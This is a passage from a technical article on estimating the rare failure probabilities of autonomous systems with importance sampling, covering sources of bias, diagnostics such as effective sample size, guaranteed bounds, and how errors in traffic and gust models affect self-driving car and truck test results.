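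An average square of 1.05 corresponds to a modest change, such as raising the probability of a gust from 10 percent to just under 19 percent. Over 200 steps, the adversary typically produces 37 gusts instead of the normal 20, and a rollout with 37 gusts has a ratio of about 1/700. More than half of rollouts under normal conditions have 20 gusts or fewer, but only about one in 1,900 of the adversary's rollouts do. A test with few rollouts therefore contains mostly rollouts with tiny ratios, and its estimate is usually far too low even if these gusts are harmless.

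*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* is motivated by this difficulty. Its abstract says that existing importance sampling methods cannot scale to long horizons and large state spaces.

An adversary that acts only at critical moments limits the variation in the weights, because the other steps leave them unchanged. In the highway tests of Feng and colleagues, 0.22 percent of the steps in a 400-metre drive on two lanes were critical, and 4.3 percent of the drives contained at least one. At 30 metres per second, that is about seven critical steps in each of those drives. If each had an average squared ratio of 1.05, the product would be 1.4, compared with about 660 if the adversary acted at all 133 steps. For a 25-kilometre drive, the same calculation gives about 3 for the critical steps and a number with 177 digits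 for all 8,333 steps.

A crash that depends only on moments the criticality measure misses stays as rare as in plain simulation. If its probability is one in 100 million, a test of 91,000 drives will almost certainly not include it, so the estimate will leave it out.

Changing every step can still leave the weights usable. In *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), Li, Reimann and colleagues simulated a random process with 2,000 time steps and 4,000 random inputs, shifting all the inputs towards the most likely way for a rare event to happen. Making the noise a hundred times weaker reduced the event's probability from 1.2 × 10⁻³ to 5.0 × 10⁻²⁰³. According to their theory, the relative error grows as the inverse fourth root of the noise strength, so keeping the same relative error requires only about ten times as many samples. The method works because the shift follows the path that most occurrences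 of the event take, which keeps their weights similar.

The remaining growth comes from the shape of the boundary between failures and safe outcomes, which a plain shift ignores. Li and colleagues adapt the proposal distribution to the curvature of that boundary and prove that its relative error shrinks as the event becomes rarer, at least near the most likely failure. Their results require a smooth boundary and a single most likely failure that dominates the rest. If another failure also matters, a shift towards the wrong one can make the variance higher than that of plain Monte Carlo. A self-driving car that can crash in dozens of different ways is unlikely to meet these conditions.

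### Errors that more rollouts do not remove

True bias can have several causes, and not all of them make the estimate too low. One cause is violating the support condition, which can happen even with a carefully designed proposal. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier proposal of this kind samples on only one side of a curved approximation to the failure boundary. Real failures can lie on the other side, which would bias the estimate. Their own proposal adds a second branch to cover that side.

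Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit itself, which steadies the estimate by cutting off the failures that matter most. If the evaluator clips weights at 0.01 in the test with gust probability 0.95, the number of rollouts for a 10 percent relative error falls from 91,100 to about 29,000. But the estimate then settles at 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, nearly eight times below the true value. (Feng and colleagues clip the reward during training, which can make the adversary less efficient but does not bias the final estimate, because its weights are not clipped.)

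Self-normalised weights can instead make the estimate too high. This method divides the total weight of the failures by the total weight of all rollouts, rather than by the number of rollouts, so it works even when the evaluator knows the nominal probabilities only up to a constant factor. But the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, so the estimate is biased for any finite number of rollouts. It becomes unusable when the adversary mostly excludes safe rollouts, although such an adversary is good for the ordinary estimate. With the overly aggressive gusts, for example, all 100 rollouts fail in more than 99 percent of tests, which makes the two totals equal and the estimated failure probability 1.

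Stopping the test when the results look stable is a less obvious source of bias. Suppose the evaluator using the adversary with gust probability 0.95 stops when the estimated half-width of the 90 percent confidence interval falls to 30 percent of the estimate, the target that Feng and colleagues use. A test without six-gust failures appears to reach this target after about 2,600 rollouts. About 8 percent of tests reach that point without such a failure, and their estimates are about 16 times too low. Once six-gust failures appear, the evaluator typically has to continue to about 27,000 rollouts. The rule therefore tends to end tests early when their estimates are low.

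Xu and colleagues stopped their grid-world tests once the estimate had nearly stopped changing. This rule has the same weakness, because an estimate can barely change for a long time before the first failure with a large weight. Stopping rules can also push the estimate up. If an evaluator using plain Monte Carlo stops at the first failure and reports one divided by the number of rollouts, the estimate for a one-in-a-million failure will be nearly 14 times too high on average. Choosing the number of rollouts in advance avoids both problems. The evaluator can base that number on a pilot test, provided that the estimate uses only new rollouts.

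Finally, reading p from a learned value function, as Xu and colleagues do, can make the estimate too high or too low. The grid version of their algorithm greatly overestimated the probability of the rarer junction crash but gave almost zero for the spacecraft. More rollouts help only if they improve the learned function, and a coarse grid limits how accurate that function can become.

### Reusing the rollouts from training

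Changing the adversary during a test need not bias the estimate. The policy-gradient algorithm of Corso and colleagues, which counts its training rollouts towards the estimate, uses 250 successive adversaries in a test of 50,000 rollouts. Each adversary depends on earlier rollouts but is fixed before its own round begins, so the proof that importance sampling is unbiased applies to each round separately, and the average over all rounds is also unbiased. For this to hold, every adversary must satisfy the support condition, and the evaluator must weight each rollout by the adversary, or set of adversaries, in use when it ran. The number of rounds, and how much each counts towards the final estimate, must not depend on the results.

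Some changes that look like improvements break these conditions:

- Recalculating the old weights with the newest adversary tends to make the estimate too low. Training has raised the probabilities of exactly the failures in the old data, and dividing by the higher probabilities makes their weights too small.
- Giving more influence to rounds with a small observed variance also lowers the estimate. In the test with gust probability 0.95, a batch with one seven-gust failure and none with six would count about 29,000 times as much as a batch with one six-gust failure.
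- Leaving out early rounds because they contain no failures makes the estimate too high. A round of 200 ordinary pendulum rollouts that happens to contain one failure gives an estimate of 1/200, about 200 times the true value, and the many rounds with none are needed to balance it.

Keeping every round also has a drawback, because an early adversary may produce a failure with a very large weight, and that failure stays in the average. The simplest alternative is to freeze the trained adversary and estimate p from new rollouts only, which discards the information in the training rollouts.

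### What mixing in ordinary rollouts can fix

Defensive importance sampling guards against very large weights by drawing a share ε of the rollouts from the nominal distribution and the rest from the adversary. The weight of any rollout is then

w(x) = p₀(x) / [ε p₀(x) + (1 − ε) q(x)]

The denominator is at least εp₀(x), so no weight exceeds 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, a test needs at most about ten times as many rollouts as plain Monte Carlo, however bad the adversary is. If the adversary is good, the ordinary rollouts are mostly wasted. The test then needs at most slightly more than 11 percent extra rollouts when the weights vary widely, and somewhat more when they are already nearly equal.

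The evaluator can instead mix at every step, as Lipkis and Agogino do. The table shows how many rollouts are needed with each kind of mixing to reach a 10 percent relative error, for three gust adversaries and ε at 0.1.

| Gust probability | No mixing | Mixing per rollout | Mixing per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 throughout | 252 | 292 | 271 |
| 0.95 throughout | 91,100 | 99,700 | 2,900 |
| 0.95 in the first six steps, then 0.1 | 55 million | 1.5 million | 1.3 million |

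Mixing per rollout works for the third adversary, which gives some failures weights above 1,000, but not for the second. The second adversary's six-gust failures have a weight of 0.143, which is far below the limit of 10 but still too large for a short test. Mixing per step helps with both because it makes the adversary itself less aggressive, lowering a gust probability of 0.95 to 0.865.

Mixing per step loses its advantage over long rollouts because the limits for each step multiply. In the example with 200 harmless steps, it reduces the average squared weight only from 17,000 to about 3,800, while mixing per rollout keeps it below 10. The highway adversary of Feng and colleagues also mixes per step, because the selected vehicle still drives normally with some probability. That probability can be as low as 0.001, so the ratio at a single critical moment can reach about 1,000.

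Mixing in nominal rollouts mostly did not help with the pendulum. Corso and colleagues tried 12 combinations of algorithm, torque type and number of proposals, and the average absolute error increased in seven, decreased in three and stayed the same in two. For one policy-gradient proposal with five torques, it rose from 22 to 37 percent. If half of the 50,000 rollouts came from the nominal distribution, those 25,000 would contain only 0.6 failures on average. With continuous torques, the estimate was about half the true probability, and mixing only reduced the error from 51 to 50 percent. Falls in the direction that the proposal missed occur only about once in 100,000 nominal rollouts.

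## How can an evaluator tell whether the estimate is reliable?

The ten pendulum estimates that were half the true probability were also close to one another, so an evaluator could not have detected the error from the results. The standard error, the usual measure of reliability, is calculated from the scatter of the weighted results. A failure mode that never appears adds nothing to that scatter, so an adversary that misses a mode makes both the estimate and the standard error too small.

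Suppose a standard normal variable causes a failure above 4 or below −3, and the proposal moves its mean to 4. In 10,000 runs, the evaluator will see only failures above 4 and report a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of about 2 percent. The true probability is 1.38 × 10⁻³, about 44 times the estimate. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that as the thresholds move outwards, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the one calculated from the runs very probably grows only polynomially. In one of their experiments, a cross-entropy method found only one of the two failure regions. Its estimates were about 50 percent too low, although their calculated relative errors were mostly below 5 percent.

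Uesato and colleagues argue that their adversary must cover all the important failures, because the variance would be very large if it badly undersampled any of them. This is true of the actual variance, which they could observe by repeating the test many times and comparing the results with a reference value. An evaluator who runs the test once has only the variance calculated from that test, which *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) describes as inherently unreliable for judging convergence.

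### Effective sample size

The most common diagnostic for importance sampling is the effective sample size, a rough count of how many rollouts the estimate really depends on. If zᵢ = f(xᵢ)w(xᵢ) is the weighted result of rollout i, then

ESS = (Σ zᵢ)² / Σ zᵢ²

According to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), the effective sample size ranges from 1, when a single weight makes up the whole total, to N, when all weights are equal. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) found that deriving the formula takes so many assumptions and approximations that the formula is hard to defend even as an approximation of what it is meant to measure.

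Many programs calculate the effective sample size from the weights of all rollouts, including safe ones, which is misleading for rare failures. In the ten-step gust example with a gust probability of 0.6, this calculation gives an effective sample size of only about 5 for a typical test of 253 rollouts, because a few rollouts with two gusts make up most of the total weight. The estimate of p is still accurate to 10 percent. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) repeats the general criticism that diagnostics based only on weights do not account for the quantity being averaged.

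The version above, which counts safe rollouts as zero, contains the same information as the standard error. Writing out the calculated variance and dividing it by the square of the estimate gives

(calculated relative error)² = 1/ESS − 1/N

The effective sample size therefore also fails to reveal failures that the adversary never produces. The table gives the effective sample size for typical gust tests and for a pendulum that falls left or right with a probability of 10⁻⁵ each. The pendulum's adversary reproduces the left falls perfectly but never produces a right one.

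| Test | Estimate | ESS | Calculated relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust probability 0.6, 253 rollouts | 1% too low | 71 | 10% |
| Gust probability 0.95, 100 rollouts, one failure with seven gusts and none with six | 17 times too low | 1.1 | 95% |
| The same, with no failures with six or seven gusts | 390 times too low | 8 | 34% |
| Pendulum, left falls only, 1,000 rollouts | half of p | 1,000 | 0% |

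An effective sample size of 1.1 shows that one rollout dominates the estimate. Without that rollout, the effective sample size rises to 8, but the estimate gets worse. The pendulum test has the highest possible effective sample size because all its weights equal 10⁻⁵.

Jian Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, measured the same effect in neural networks that learn to sample from a given distribution. A sampler that matched one of eight components exactly had an effective sample size of 98 to 100 percent of its draws but missed 87 percent of the distribution. Trained networks that covered two of the eight had effective sample sizes of 91 to 97 percent. Xu also proved that a sampler has a high effective sample size if it is accurate wherever it samples, no matter how much of the distribution it misses.

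### What other checks can detect

If the support condition holds for all rollouts, including safe ones, the importance weights average 1. If the adversary cannot produce some rollouts, the average falls below 1 by their total nominal probability. For the pendulum, an adversary that produced every kind of rollout except right falls would have an average weight of 0.99999, which no test could distinguish from 1. Checking the average also raises false alarms. In two out of three tests with a gust probability of 0.6, no rollout has fewer than two gusts, and the average weight is only around a quarter.

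Checking whether an average is near 1 is more useful for finding programming errors. The ratio p₀/q at each step also averages 1, and it varies much less than the weight of a whole rollout. Over the 2,530 steps of that gust test, the average ratio should be 1 with a standard error of 0.02, so a mistake in the recorded probabilities would probably show up.

Freezing the adversary and estimating p from new rollouts guards against errors from reusing training data, choosing which rounds to keep, or reading p from a learned value function. If the new estimate differs from the old one by much more than the standard errors allow, the evaluator should discard the old one. But the new rollouts will usually miss any failure mode that the adversary missed in training.

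Retraining with different random seeds can reveal a missed failure mode, provided the evaluator compares the failures as well as the estimates. Suppose each pendulum adversary settles on left or right falls by chance. Every estimate is then half of p, so the estimates match, but the chance that five adversaries all settle on the same side is only 1 in 16. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) recommends starting from widely spread points for this reason. It describes a diagnostic based on how heavy the tail of the weights is, and shows that this diagnostic gives a perfect score to an approximation that covers only one of two separate peaks. Agreement between repetitions does not prove that the estimate is accurate either. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that, for Markov chain samplers, a standard comparison of several independent chains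 has a nontrivial probability of approving an inaccurate simulation.

A better test uses failures that the adversary did not produce. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the estimate converges to p in relative terms if and only if w(x)/(pN) shrinks towards zero for failures drawn in their natural proportions. This means that adding one typical failure to the test should hardly change the estimate.

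The condition suggests a check in which the evaluator takes a failure from ordinary simulation, calculates its weight w under the adversary, and compares w/N with the estimate. With a gust probability of 0.95, a typical ordinary failure has a weight of 0.143. In a test of 100 rollouts, such a failure would add 0.00143 to the estimate, about 160 times the typical estimate. For the pendulum, five ordinary failures would include at least one fall to the right 31 times out of 32.

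Ordinary failures are hard to collect, but a separate search can find others. Jian Xu argues that detecting a missed region takes less computation than fixing the sampler, because one point in the region is enough. His check searches for peaks of the target distribution from many starting points, then tests whether the sampler visits them. On two of three test problems, it estimated the share of the distribution that the sampler missed to within 0.002, using 2.7 percent of the computation needed for training. On the third, a run with 32 starting points found only four of eight peaks, and the estimate was off by 0.29, even though the total weight of the peaks found had stopped growing, which suggested that the search was complete.

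Xu's search needs derivatives that a plain failure signal does not provide, so an evaluator of a controller would use a falsification method instead. A failure found this way may be so improbable that its large weight does not matter. The evaluator can check this by adding a proposal centred on that failure and seeing whether the estimate rises.

Test problems with a known p show whether the algorithm and the code work at all. In the grid world with moving lava, Xu and colleagues estimated failure probabilities of 3.90 to 3.94 in 1,000, and plain Monte Carlo gave 3.93 to 4.00. But the estimates from their algorithm's continuous-state version varied widely at the junction, where crashes are about 2,000 times rarer. A useful test problem must therefore match the real one in rarity of failure, length and number of failure modes. The evaluator can also add an artificial failure of known probability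 to the real simulator and check that the estimate rises by that amount.

An evaluator can also repeat the estimate for a looser definition of failure, one met often enough for plain Monte Carlo to measure. If four gusts count as a failure, the failure probability is 0.0128, and about 7,700 ordinary rollouts are enough to measure it to within 10 percent. The adversary's rollouts can be reused for this check because their weights are valid for any event. If the adversary produces gusts with probability 0.6, the estimate from its rollouts is roughly right, but at 0.95 a typical test of 100 rollouts gives an estimate about 1,500 times too low. Agreement at the looser threshold is only partial evidence that the original estimate is reliable, since a different failure mode may dominate at the real threshold.

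Cross-entropy and splitting estimates can agree and both be wrong, because splitting can miss the same failures. In the experiment where the cross-entropy estimates were 50 percent too low, Arief and colleagues also ran a splitting method, and its estimates were 30 to 40 percent too low. An evaluator comparing the two would have found that they roughly agreed.

### Running plain Monte Carlo alongside

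As a fallback, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain Monte Carlo in parallel and using its estimate only if it finds several failures. The evaluator doesn't have to diagnose the adversary to do this. With one ordinary rollout for each adversarial one, a test of the humanoid takes at most 1.02 million rollouts even if the adversary is useless, twice the 510,000 that plain Monte Carlo takes alone. If the adversary works well, the test takes 30,000 rollouts instead of 15,000, and the saving over plain Monte Carlo falls from 34-fold to 17-fold.

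The limit on the number of rollouts holds only if the evaluator knows when to stop. After 15,000 ordinary humanoid rollouts, the evaluator has an 87 percent chance of having seen no fall. An evaluator who stops there without seeing one will report the adversary's estimate, even if the adversary has missed a failure mode. The ordinary rollouts then provide only an upper bound on p of 1 in 5,000, from the rule of three.

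Choosing between the estimates after seeing the data does add bias, but the bias has a simple form. Let K be the number of failures in M ordinary rollouts, and suppose the evaluator uses the plain estimate K/M when K is at least m. For rare failures, K follows a Poisson distribution with mean Mp, and the part of its average that comes from K ≥ m is Mp × P(K ≥ m − 1). If the adversary's estimate is unbiased and independent of K, the average reported value is

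p × P(K ≥ m − 1) + p × P(K < m) = p × [1 + P(K = m − 1)]

If the evaluator switches to the plain estimate only after seeing m failures, the reported value is too high on average, by a fraction equal to the chance of seeing exactly m − 1 failures. This excess is at most 20 percent when m is five and 27 percent when m is three, but it can approach 100 percent when m is one.

Pooling the rollouts from both halves avoids the choice and amounts to defensive importance sampling with a nominal share of one half. The estimate stays unbiased, with about the same limit on the number of rollouts needed. *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation* (Neufeld, György and colleagues, 2014) gives a method for choosing, during the test, which of several unbiased estimators to run next, with guarantees on the mean squared error of the combined result. But any rule that selects estimators by their observed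 variance can favor an adversary that misses a failure mode, since that adversary's results vary least.

### Bounds for a finite number of rollouts

An evaluator may prefer an upper bound on p that holds with a stated confidence. Ordinary confidence intervals for weighted results rely on the calculated variance, which can be far too small. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* derives a bound that also accounts for large weights not yet sampled. The paper concerns sets of starting conditions from which a controller is supposed to meet its specification, and the random quantity is the starting condition.

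The proof requires N independent rollouts from one fixed proposal and a known upper limit W on the weights. Mixing in a share ε of nominal rollouts provides that limit, W = 1/ε. Let p̂ be the estimate and V the sample variance of the weighted results. Then, with probability at least 1 − β,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

The middle term is an ordinary margin based on the observed variance. The last term depends only on W, N and β, so it remains even if every observed weight is the same. At 95 percent confidence it is about 8.6W/N, which is enough to protect against a missed failure mode, since a mode that never appeared in the nominal share of the rollouts probably has a probability below 3W/N.

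One experiment tested a simulated quadrotor that must be above 0.92 metres after the first second and stay below 1.5 metres throughout. With a million rollouts, 15 percent of them from the learned proposal, and β set to one in a million, the upper bound on the failure probability was 0.0138. Plain Monte Carlo gave a bound of 0.0143, and a reference run of 100 million rollouts gave a failure probability of 0.0137. In the braking-car test, the gap between the bound and the true probability shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain sampling.

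Failures are common in both tests, but when they are rare, the bound's last term cancels the saving in rollouts. Because W is at least 1, certifying p below one in a million at 95 percent confidence takes at least 8.6 million rollouts, while plain Monte Carlo needs 3 million if none of them fails. In the gust example with a 10 percent nominal share, 100,000 rollouts estimate p to within about half a percent, but the upper bound is seven times p. Reducing the last term to a tenth of p takes 5.9 million rollouts, while plain Monte Carlo can give a 95 percent upper limit within about 10 percent of p with about 1.8 million.

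The bound is much tighter if the evaluator knows a smaller maximum weight that applies only to failures. With a gust probability of 0.6, no failure can have a weight above 5.49 × 10⁻⁴, because every failure has at least six gusts. With W set to this maximum, about 2,500 rollouts typically give an upper bound only 10 percent above p. But an evaluator testing a black box does not know that every failure has at least six gusts, so they cannot use this value.

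No choice of adversary can avoid this trade-off. If we divide all possible rollouts into a million regions, each with a nominal probability of one in a million, at least one region has a probability of one in a million or less under the adversary, because the adversary's probabilities must also add up to 1. If an unknown failure mode occupies that region, the adversary needs at least as many rollouts on average as plain Monte Carlo to find it. Jian Xu proves a related result for samplers, that no finite number of queries is enough to certify that nothing is missing. A guarantee that needs fewer rollouts than plain Monte Carlo therefore requires an assumption about where failures can occur.

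### An upper bound from the shape of the failure set

Arief and colleagues assume that if a list of disturbances causes a failure, so does any list in which every entry is at least as large. They call this property orthogonal monotonicity. The ten-step controller has it because an extra gust cannot prevent a failure. So if a rollout with gusts in the first five steps is safe, every rollout with gusts in only some of those steps is safe too. The pendulum does not have this property, because a push to the right can keep it from falling over when it is tipping left.

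Their method, Deep-PrAE, has two stages:

1. Collect rollouts with any rare-event method and label each as safe or failed. Train a neural network to separate them, then shift its decision threshold until it calls a disturbance safe only if a safe rollout proves it. The region it calls dangerous now contains every real failure.
2. Find the most likely point in each part of the dangerous region and sample from a mixture of Gaussians centred on those points. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of the whole region, which is at least p.

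The second stage needs no simulation, because the network classifies each sample as inside or outside the region. A poor network makes the region too large, which makes the bound too high but not too low. The formal guarantee is that, for any chosen ε and δ, the result falls below (1 − ε)p with probability at most δ, and the number of samples needed grows only polynomially in log(1/p).

Besides monotonicity, the theorem assumes that the disturbances are Gaussian, that all failures lie on the positive side of every disturbance, and that the second-stage search finds every locally most likely point. The disturbances must also determine the outcome, because if a policy can survive a gust by luck, a safe rollout doesn't show that weaker gusts are safe.

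In the two-region experiment, Arief and colleagues took the first-stage rollouts from the cross-entropy run that had missed half the probability. Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds still contained the true probability at every setting, including one where it was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. They also tested a car following another car whose driver chose 15 random accelerations over a minute. The bounds looked consistent, but plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes, so it could not be used to check them. Arief and colleagues describe this problem as only close to monotone, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

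### What to report

A reader can judge an estimate of p only if the evaluator publishes enough to repeat these checks:

- the number of rollouts, how the evaluator decided when to stop, and whether the estimate includes training rollouts
- the number of failures, the effective sample size calculated from failures, and the share of the estimate that comes from the largest weight
- the nominal share in the proposal, the resulting limit on the weights, and any clipping
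- the estimate from each training seed, with the contribution of each failure mode
- the weights of any failures found by other means, such as ordinary simulation or a separate search
- results on problems with a known p and at easier thresholds, including the ones where the method did badly
- the number of ordinary rollouts and how many failed
- for a guaranteed bound, its confidence level and every assumption about the failures

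Results from ordinary rollouts are worth reporting alongside the headline estimate because they give an upper limit on the failure probability that does not depend on the adversary. For the humanoid, an evaluator might report an estimated failure probability of 1 in 110,000 from 15,000 adversarial rollouts and an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 from 15,000 ordinary rollouts without a fall. The claim that the failure probability is 22 times lower than this limit depends on the adversary having found every important way to fall.

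## What does the estimate say about the real system?

An estimate that passes every check is close to p, the failure probability under the nominal distribution. If gusts are more frequent in reality than in that distribution, even the exact value of p is wrong for the real machine. Feng and colleagues call their crash-rate estimate unbiased because its average equals that of ordinary simulation. They add that ordinary simulation can represent real driving because they built it from recorded traffic, but importance sampling cannot test that claim.

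The simulation can be wrong in two ways. The probabilities p₀(x) may not match how often the disturbances really occur, and the outcome f(x) may differ from the real one because the simulated tyres, brakes or sensors don't behave like real ones. The simulator's dynamics cancel out of the importance weight, but this does not correct unrealistic dynamics.

### A small error in the gust model

If the true gust probability in the ten-step example is 0.12 instead of 0.1, the probability of six or more gusts is 4.07 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 1.47 × 10⁻⁴. A 20 percent increase in the gust probability makes failure 2.8 times as likely, because a failure takes at least six gusts and the increase applies to each one. More rollouts do not correct for a wrong gust probability, because they only bring the estimate closer to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴.

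The evaluator can at least check how much the assumption matters without running new rollouts, because the nominal probability appears only in the numerator of the weight. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.12 raises the weight of a six-gust failure from 5.49 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.50 × 10⁻³. With the new weights, the typical test of 253 rollouts described earlier gives an estimate of 4.04 × 10⁻⁴, within 1 percent of the correct value for the new model.

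If an engineer records 900 time steps and finds gusts in 90 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gust probability runs from about 0.08 to 0.12. The failure probability p varies tenfold over that range.

| Gust model | Average gust probability | Failure probability p | Compared with the nominal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every step | 0.10 | 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 0.08 at every step | 0.08 | 4.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.28 times |
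| 0.12 at every step | 0.12 | 4.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 times |
| 0.05 on half of all days, 0.15 on the rest | 0.10 | 6.93 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 times |

Reducing the uncertainty in p to a relative error of 10 percent would take about 28,500 recorded steps, the number in 2,850 real runs. The simulation reaches the same precision with 252 rollouts, so measuring the wind would take more work than testing the controller.

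The last row of the table is more worrying because the nominal model has the average gust probability exactly right. The error is that it treats every step as independent, whereas the real gusts cluster on windy days. An engineer who only counted gusts would not detect this error or be able to correct the estimate, however many gusts they counted.

Errors in the model's probabilities compound over longer chains of events. If a crash requires 20 successive actions by other drivers and the model understates the probability of each by a factor of 1.1, the estimated crash probability is 6.7 times too low.

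### Why the rarest failures rest on the least data

The drone from the earlier example crashes in gusts more than four standard deviations above the mean. If gust strength follows a normal distribution, one gust in 32,000 is that strong. The logistic distribution has a similar bell shape with slightly heavier tails. With the same mean and standard deviation, it puts 94.8 percent of gusts within two standard deviations of the mean, compared with 95.4 percent for the normal distribution. But under the logistic distribution, a gust strong enough to crash the drone is 22 times as likely, about one in 1,400. A record of 1,000 gusts would contain none that strong about half the time even if the logistic distribution were correct.

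Ordinary data therefore fit the middle of the model well, but the choice of formula determines the part that matters for failures. An adversary concentrates the tests in that part.

Driving data have the same gap. For a separate test of how a car responds to others cutting in, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a large driving dataset. A kind of cut-in that makes up one in 100,000 would have an 89 percent chance of being absent from a sample of that size. The standard driver models in the traffic simulator SUMO are designed never to crash, so Feng and colleagues had to replace them. If the nominal model gives a dangerous manoeuvre a probability of zero, the manoeuvre's weight is also zero, and the estimate leaves out any crash that results from it.

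Liu and colleagues fill the gap with a model of human error. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can make the driver cut in dangerously or run a red light. They then adjust the probabilities of the errors over several rounds, multiplying each by a factor between 0.5 and 2, until the simulated mix of crash types is as close as possible to the real one. The simulated human drivers end up with 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash records.

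That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the environment was calibrated to match crash statistics. It also doesn't show how the same drivers would affect an automated car. Suppose that human drivers face 300 dangerous cut-ins per million miles and fail to avoid one in 100, which gives three crashes. They would have the same crash record if they faced 30 dangerous cut-ins and failed to avoid one in ten. But an automated car that fails to avoid half of them would crash 150 times per million miles in the first case and 15 times in the second. Crash records determine only the product of the cut-in rate and the failure rate, so a developer needs data on near misses to estimate each one separately.

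### A real car among simulated traffic

Testing a physical car removes some of these doubts. Feng and colleagues drove a Lincoln MKZ running the Autoware driving software on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility (ACM) in Michigan and on the urban track at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. "The background vehicles are virtual," said Mcity's director, Henry Liu, in its *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). A computer synchronized a simulated copy of the track with the real one, and the adversary controlled the other vehicles in that copy, where it had been trained.

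The car received the positions of these vehicles by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The steering, the brakes, the road surface and the driving software's decisions were real. The car's cameras and laser scanner did not have to detect the other vehicles, so the test could not reveal detection failures.

The estimates reached a 30 percent relative half-width after about 156 tests at ACM and 117 at Mcity. Feng and colleagues report that plain Monte Carlo would have needed 25 million and 21 million tests, or about 160,000 and 180,000 times as many. Given those counts and a 90 percent confidence level, the plain Monte Carlo formula implies crash rates of about 1.2 per million tests at ACM and 1.4 per million at Mcity.

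The car must have hit virtual vehicles at least two dozen times on each track, which would not have been acceptable with real traffic. A 30 percent half-width implies a relative error of 18 percent. At that error, the effective sample size is about 25 at ACM and 24 at Mcity, and it cannot exceed the number of failures.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge a serious limitation of these estimates, though. Testing against their full traffic model would have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so they used a simpler model of human drivers on the tracks. The crash rates therefore describe a real car among simplified drivers. If one test was one lap, the ACM result is about 0.5 crashes per million miles, a quarter of the 1.9 that the same paper gives for American drivers. This doesn't show that the car was four times as safe as a human driver.

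Most of the gap between this saving and the 2,000-fold saving on the simulated highway probably comes from the same simplification. The headline of Mcity's announcement gives a factor of 1,000, while its text gives a 99.99 percent reduction in test miles, which is a factor of 10,000. All of these figures depend on the traffic model as well as the method.

### The same track, a different answer

Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware.Universe, a newer version of the software, from about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity. The earlier track tests at Mcity implied about 1.4 crashes per million laps, so the new rate is more than 1,000 times as high for any plausible lap length. The two studies used different software, routes and models of human drivers, so nobody can tell from the published numbers how much of the gap is due to the car and how much to the traffic.

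Some of the crashes depend on the traffic model. Autoware.Universe did not slow down for drivers who pushed into a roundabout when it had the right of way, and it hit several of them. If the simulated drivers push in twice as often as real ones do, this part of the crash rate is twice as high as it should be.

The main finding can hold despite errors of that size. If the traffic model made the car's crash rate look ten times too high, the real rate would still be about 100 times that of human drivers. A developer who wants to show that a car is 20 percent safer than a human driver could not rely on an estimate with errors that large.

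Liu and colleagues also ran the assessment on a physical track, where they drove an Autoware-equipped Lincoln for several laps among virtual vehicles. The Lincoln had various crashes, including one with a virtual car that ran a red light. In a separate test, they tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving with a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. The table shows which parts of each physical test were real.

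| | Lincoln (Feng and colleagues) | Lincoln (Liu and colleagues) | Tesla (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and road | real | real | real |
| Other road users | virtual | virtual | physical dummies |
| How the car located them | radio messages | exact positions sent to its software | its own sensors |
| Result | crash rate, to a 30% relative half-width | several crashes, no rate | ten cases, all passed |

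Liu and colleagues bypassed perception in the simulated laps, so the estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles excludes any crash in which the car fails to notice something, whereas the human crash rate includes drivers who did not look. The Tesla test included perception but gave no crash rate. Its ten passes would establish little about the car even if the cases had been a random sample, since a car that fails one case in four has a 6 percent chance of passing ten in a row. Liu and colleagues present the track tests as demonstrations that the procedure works.

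Failures found this way can be useful even if their estimated frequency is wrong. In one small roundabout, Autoware.Universe got stuck whenever another car entered at a particular position and forced it to replan its path. Liu and colleagues reported the bug, and the developers fixed it without needing to know how often real drivers enter a roundabout at that position.

### A commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* tests a commercial planner that drives a truck. Three of the paper's authors work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. The paper describes the planner as the first commercial one tested with both adaptive stress testing and DiFS. In the main scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

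The truck did not crash in 2,000 plain Monte Carlo runs. With adaptive stress testing it crashed in 94.6 percent of 300 runs, and with DiFS in 3.1 percent. These last two figures are failure rates under the search, not estimates of p. Applied to the 2,000 crash-free runs, the rule of three puts p below one in 667 for this scenario at 95 percent confidence, and the published runs support no other statement about p. The researchers judge that four of the nine crashes DiFS found were physically unavoidable with the truck's brakes and that five were planner failures.

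Even a probability calculated from these runs would depend on an assumed noise model. The researchers specified the position errors instead of measuring the truck's sensors. The standard deviation of these errors grows with distance, from 1 metre at zero range to 2 metres at 50 metres along the road. The researchers treated this as an upper limit, and they argue that a truck whose sensors stay within it should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

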